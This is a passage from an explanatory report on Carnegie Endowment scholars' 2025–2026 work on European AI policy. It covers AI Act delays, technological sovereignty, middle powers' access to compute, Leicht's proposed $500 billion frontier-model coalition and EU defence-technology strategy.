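This argument is most persuasive for small companies. A start-up must work out which laws apply to it before it has much revenue, while a company like Google can spread its legal costs over a huge business. Some founders choose safer projects or move abroad. Overlapping laws add to the problem, and critics of the liability directive feared it would clash with existing rules on defective products, machinery and consumer rights. Heavy regulation may therefore protect the large American companies it is supposed to restrain. Simpler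 rules, applied uniformly across member states, would also reduce the market divisions Csernatoni complains about, and she accepts that they would help.

The EU has since given the critics part of what they wanted. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months and eased some of the Act's other requirements.

Csernatoni's paper does not address a justification for the delay, which is that companies cannot be sure what counts as compliance until the standards are finished. But the delay also means that a job applicant whom an AI system rejects unfairly in 2027 will lack protections that the original timetable would have provided.

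The changes look more like a postponement with some trimming than the dismantling that Csernatoni feared. The act still grades AI by risk, and its main regulator is stronger. The withdrawal of the liability directive fits her warning better, because it removed a planned protection altogether. It is too early to know whether any of this has brought more investment to Europe.

### Sovereignty, national interests and democratic control

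Csernatoni's programme needs the support of 27 governments. In *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* (Csernatoni and Ülgen, 2025), which Carnegie Europe published on 2 June 2025, she was frank about how hard that would be to get. Ülgen interviewed her about a chapter she had written for a collection he co-edited, so the text records few of his own opinions.

She explained that the Commission writes common rules, but most of the money for industry comes from national budgets. France and Germany support European projects in principle but protect their own companies. Smaller countries fear that a single plan would favour the large ones. Some eastern and Baltic members want to stay close to American standards because they depend on the United States for their security. National authorities also enforce many of the EU's digital laws, with varying enthusiasm. Her answers are a serious objection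 to the paper she had published two weeks earlier, since both large-scale investment and the EuroStack would require governments to pool money they prefer to spend at home.

She was also a little more open to compromise on the AI Act. She told Ülgen that "a dose of pragmatism" could make the law less divisive across the Atlantic, but that the EU would lose credibility if it weakened the law too far. She did not say how far would be too far. She warned that a dispute over AI could spread to quantum computing, where European projects often depend on American hardware and expertise.

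In a paper the same month, Richard Youngs, another Carnegie Europe scholar, argued that citizens' democratic control over technology should come ahead of sovereignty. Csernatoni wants both, and usually treats each as supporting the other, with Europe building its own technology and EU law holding the owners to account.

The two aims can conflict, however, as an example in her May paper shows. The AI Act exempts national security, which she reads as allowing governments to use AI for mass surveillance at protests or borders. If a government bought such a system from a European company instead of an American one, Europe would be more sovereign, but its citizens would have no more control than before. Csernatoni is uneasy about the exemption, yet she describes it as partly a concession to defence needs and wants Europe to develop military AI. Youngs's order of priorities gives a clearer reason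 to refuse such a system.

Ülgen and Csernatoni differ less sharply, mainly over the burden of regulation and the remedies they emphasise. On the podcast, Ülgen said that the EU's broad approach "necessarily increases the regulatory burden" on some companies. Csernatoni played down that burden and, as in 2024, expected clear rules to build trust in AI. To counter chatbot bias, Ülgen looked mainly to better-informed users and more open developers, while Csernatoni put more faith in enforceable laws.

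## 2026: middle powers, defence technology and a new Carnegie president

Hadrien Pouget's work for the Technology Program had dealt mainly with how officials should apply the AI Act. In 2026 Anton Leicht, another member of the program, turned to what Europe should do about AI it does not build, a question Csernatoni had been asking in Brussels. Before joining Carnegie, Leicht worked in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Anton Leicht* page. He writes about middle powers, countries other than the United States and China that have economic or political weight but do not lead in frontier AI. Most of his advice applies to Europe, so two Carnegie teams now publish proposals on Europe's AI choices.

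### The case for adapting AI instead of building it

In February, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers cannot win the race to build frontier AI but can lead in adapting it to their governments and economies. Dean Ball has advised the White House on AI. Carnegie lists the paper under its Technology Program, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also published it.

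Middle powers have working bureaucracies and industries that AI could improve, which the poorest countries often lack. But Leicht and Ball expect AI to upset every country's industrial strategy, and think it could weaken the state's advantage in information and make attacks harder to stop. These effects will reach middle powers whether or not they build the models, so governments that put off reform while "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives" would suffer the disruption without the benefits.

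Leicht and Ball left four hard problems open:

- how to guarantee lasting access to imported frontier AI;
- how to reform the public sector so that AI can improve it;
- which valuable part of the AI economy a country could control;
- how to support citizens when income moves from wages to capital, and from their own country to the countries that build AI.

The last problem limits what adoption can achieve, because even if a country uses AI very well, much of the profit could still go to companies in California.

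In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposed a trade he calls "compute for access". A government helps an American developer get data centres, and in return the developer guarantees AI services to the state and sets reliable terms for private companies. He thought the technology deal between Britain and the United States came closest, but it had stalled.

Leicht distinguished three risks for importers. A supplier might raise its prices, which a country can counter by staying able to switch models. A supplier might also ration computing power, so he advised buying from several providers in different places. Finally, the exporting country might cut off access entirely, though he considered this a distant possibility because it would ruin the exporter's credibility. As insurance, he suggested secure data centres for national security work and a developer such as Mistral as a shared European fallback.

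### Europe's shortage of computing power

On 6 May 2026 Leicht spoke about middle powers at a Carnegie conference in Washington, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Europe's 'Middle Powers' Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026). He said Europe's first big problem was scale. American investors fund large and sometimes speculative data centres, while European projects depend more on public funds and cautious backers. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress replied that Europe has unusual industrial data that could make it competitive in particular sectors. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said middle powers would have to negotiate for American technology. The fourth panellist, Sam Winter-Levy, was from the Technology Program, as was Leicht, and no one on the panel was from Carnegie Europe.

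A month later, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) reported in *The Compute Coalition* that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025 and the EU less than 5 percent. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to have less computing power than one site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

The EU's main response is a plan to build large computing clusters, called "AI gigafactories", across the bloc. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. The same month, OpenAI took delivery of the first chips at a site in Abilene, Texas, which was running about 100,000 of them by December. Nobody had begun to build a gigafactory when the Carnegie paper appeared in June 2026.

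Phillips-Robins and his co-authors modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that speed matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks. An American site has a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. A year's delay reduces that by about $550 million, while a doubling of electricity prices reduces it by $441 million. They estimated that a typical large project takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Finland did much better than Germany and would overtake the United States if American projects were delayed by a year.

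They therefore advised governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of spending on subsidies. The model relies on public data about a secretive industry, and they trust its trends more than any single figure. It also leaves out the time developers spend on land permits and planning before a project is approved. If that stage is slower in Europe, the model underestimates the gap.

### Leicht's $500 billion plan

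In June 2026 a US export-control directive against Anthropic took the company's leading model, Claude Fable 5, offline for everyone. Within days, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) set out what a group of allied democracies would have to do to build their own frontier model. Leicht wrote that Washington had acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and had not seriously considered the effect on its allies.

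He put the cost at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to run them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and industry on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including researchers hired from American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying existing companies and teams | $25 billion |
| Rented and repurposed computers until the new sites open | $25 billion |
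| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the early work | $3 billion |

Leicht offers these figures as orders of magnitude and says he is not an expert on chips or data centres. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, because Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably prefer their own deals with Washington. Governments would supply most of the money, but the project would run like a private company.

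The plan's obvious weakness is that Washington could stop the American company Nvidia from selling the coalition the chips. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to restrict exports of what the American industry needs, such as the European machines that print the most advanced chips, and count on Nvidia to argue its case in Washington. He calls this "a highly risky bet", since it would use up Europe's best bargaining tool.

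On 19 June Leicht discussed the plan in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and produces a podcast. The introduction gives only part of his position, that middle powers should build frontier models together. He still preferred to trade data centres for access, and he thought the joint project probably would not happen. In the essay, too, he called access deals and effective adoption "our best shot".

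The June plan therefore extends the February argument to the case in which access fails. But he conceded that sceptics like himself had dismissed a sovereign frontier model too readily. He also lost faith in the fallback he had proposed in *Import Imperatives*, a European company some months behind the frontier. He now argued that such a company would be of little use if the United States withheld the best models.

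### A joint paper on infrastructure

On 29 July 2026 Carnegie published a paper by Csernatoni and Alicia Wanless, who directs the Technology Program's Information Environment Project. It is the first known research paper dealing with AI with authors from both teams, although AI is only one of its themes. The EU partly funded it through EU Cyber Direct. Another Carnegie page lists both of them on a Technology Program project, so their cooperation may go beyond this paper.

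In *Assessing Information Ecosystems*, Csernatoni and Wanless (2026) criticise the term "hybrid threats", which European officials use for almost any hostile act short of open war, from cut cables to disinformation. They think the term mixes up three problems that need different remedies. Deliberate attacks call for sanctions or police work. Careless business decisions that leave systems fragile call for regulation and liability. Other harm arises unintentionally from interactions among many people and companies, and governments can only monitor it and adapt.

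Their main example is Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the constitutional court annulled after coordinated promotion on TikTok and suspected Russian interference. The EU's diplomatic service, the Commission, the Romanian authorities and the intelligence services each handled part of the case. Csernatoni and Wanless want regular national assessments of how information reaches people and which foreign services it depends on. They also propose temporary teams for crises, each with a clear leader and an end date.

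They admit that the EU combined several responses in the Romanian case, which makes the need for new teams less obvious. They also do not show that such a team has worked better elsewhere. Their complaint about responsibility is more convincing, because a country under pressure has little time to decide who is in charge.

Csernatoni and Wanless argue that AI makes the problem worse by letting attackers produce false content in bulk and, increasingly, run campaigns with little supervision. They also apply their argument to technological sovereignty, saying that citizens and public authorities should be able to inspect and challenge the systems they depend on. European ownership is not enough, they write, because "sovereignty without democratic governance is simply dependence with extra steps". Richard Youngs took a similar position in 2025, though Csernatoni and Wanless still expect sovereignty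 and democratic control to reinforce each other.

### Adoption or ownership

The clearest contrast over European infrastructure is between Leicht and Csernatoni. The disagreement is not simply between Carnegie's Washington and Brussels offices, because Wanless works in the Technology Program.

Leicht's best argument for adopting AI without owning it is that most of the benefit comes from using good systems. Governments that sponsor a national champion are tempted to force it on their own companies and officials, who then compete with worse tools. His example is French civil servants who struggle with an official video-call system and end up using the telephone.

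Csernatoni's best argument is that adoption deepens dependence. Csernatoni (2026) notes in *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech* that, by some estimates, the EU imports about 80 percent of its digital infrastructure. The more of its essential work Europe moves onto foreign systems, the more it loses when a supplier changes the terms. But she considers complete self-sufficiency neither affordable nor desirable, and Leicht wants some sovereign data centres for national security. Leicht's case is stronger for ordinary office work, where a company can switch suppliers. A few weeks without service could be disastrous for armies and power grids, so the case for owning their systems is hard to dismiss.

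They are closer to agreeing on whether Europe can trust American suppliers. After the Fable shutdown, Leicht wrote that no ally could truly rely on American frontier AI. He hopes to manage the risk by giving American companies a stake in Europe, so that they lobby Washington to keep access open. On the podcast, he suggested that a country offer a gigawatt of data-centre capacity within one to two years. His colleagues estimate that Germany would need three and a half years for a typical large project, so its offer would not be very attractive.

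Csernatoni and Pawlak also warn that Washington can change how a model behaves as well as who may use it. In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI won a military contract within hours. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that European users need their own safeguards, because a supplier may not be able to keep its promises.

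Both episodes also weaken Leicht's hope that companies can protect their foreign customers, since Anthropic could not protect itself. However, the June directive disabled the models for Americans too, which gave Washington a reason to end the disruption. Anthropic had a successor on the market by November, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026), so the interruption was probably temporary. Europe still had no way to shorten it.

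Europe and its allies could probably raise $500 billion to build frontier models if they treated this as a matter of survival. Leicht compares the sum to Germany's special debt packages, shared among more countries. But it comes to $125 billion a year, about four times the annual cost of the EuroStack. American companies would also keep advancing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that five of them will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match this.

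guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, offers a cheaper alternative to Leicht's project. Middle powers would first pool their bargaining power, including their hold on parts of the chip supply chain, to negotiate for access. If the coalition fell apart, its members would at least have learned this before spending $500 billion.

Csernatoni wants European models for sensitive functions but does not ask Europe to match the American frontier. With Pawlak, she recommends AI for cyber defence, backup systems and faster recovery from attacks. Leicht regards partial measures as a poor answer to a real cut-off, but this seems too strict, because a hospital that has lost access to the best model is still better off with an older one than with none.

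The Commission has chosen a modest version of this approach. Its draft Cloud and AI Development Act, presented in June 2026, names cybersecurity as a key sector for pioneering projects in frontier AI. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that adopting and implementing the law will take years.

### Defence technology without a strategy

Csernatoni applied the same concern about dependence to defence. In a commentary on 23 June 2026, she argued that the EU was paying for new defence technology without deciding what kind of war it was preparing for.

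The EU already has flagship projects for drones, the eastern border, missile defence and satellites. Csernatoni considers them necessary but writes that "a shield is a posture, not a strategy". They deal more with how Europe might absorb an attack than with how it would take the initiative. The EU also regulates civilian AI under one set of principles and promotes military technology under another, although the same model can automate office work or help to select targets.

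She wants the EU's forthcoming security strategy to settle these questions. It should identify where Europe needs its own computing power and models, and where a trusted foreign partner is good enough. It should explain how civilian inventions can reach the armed forces, and how military advances can reach the wider economy, without turning every start-up into a defence contractor. It should also specify which judgements people must make themselves, because AI shortens the time for a decision and operators tend to trust a machine's advice too much.

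Csernatoni reports a serious objection from several governments, which believe that decisions about military equipment belong to them and to NATO. Others ask why the EU needs another strategy when it has not carried out its existing ones. The Commission says that Ukraine's experience shows the value of rapid innovation, but a long negotiation among 27 governments could delay equipment that the eastern members need now.

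Her strongest reply is that some choices are hard to reverse. An army can replace a drone fairly quickly, but it may depend for decades on the cloud service or satellite network the drone uses. The EU could keep buying urgent equipment while it works out a strategy for the infrastructure. That would answer much of the objection about delay, but it wouldn't settle whether Brussels should make these decisions at all.

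### The change of president

The 2026 Carnegie papers discussed above all appeared before Avril Haines succeeded Cuéllar as president in September. Two months later, Rosa Balfour was still director of Carnegie Europe. There is no public record of Haines reorganising Carnegie Europe or the Technology Program.

The known staff changes have no documented link to Haines. Broadband Breakfast described Leicht as a visiting scholar in May, and Carnegie now lists him as a fellow. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who helped write the study of data centres, is listed on its page as a former fellow. The two teams are not known to have produced a new joint paper, event or podcast in Haines's first two months.
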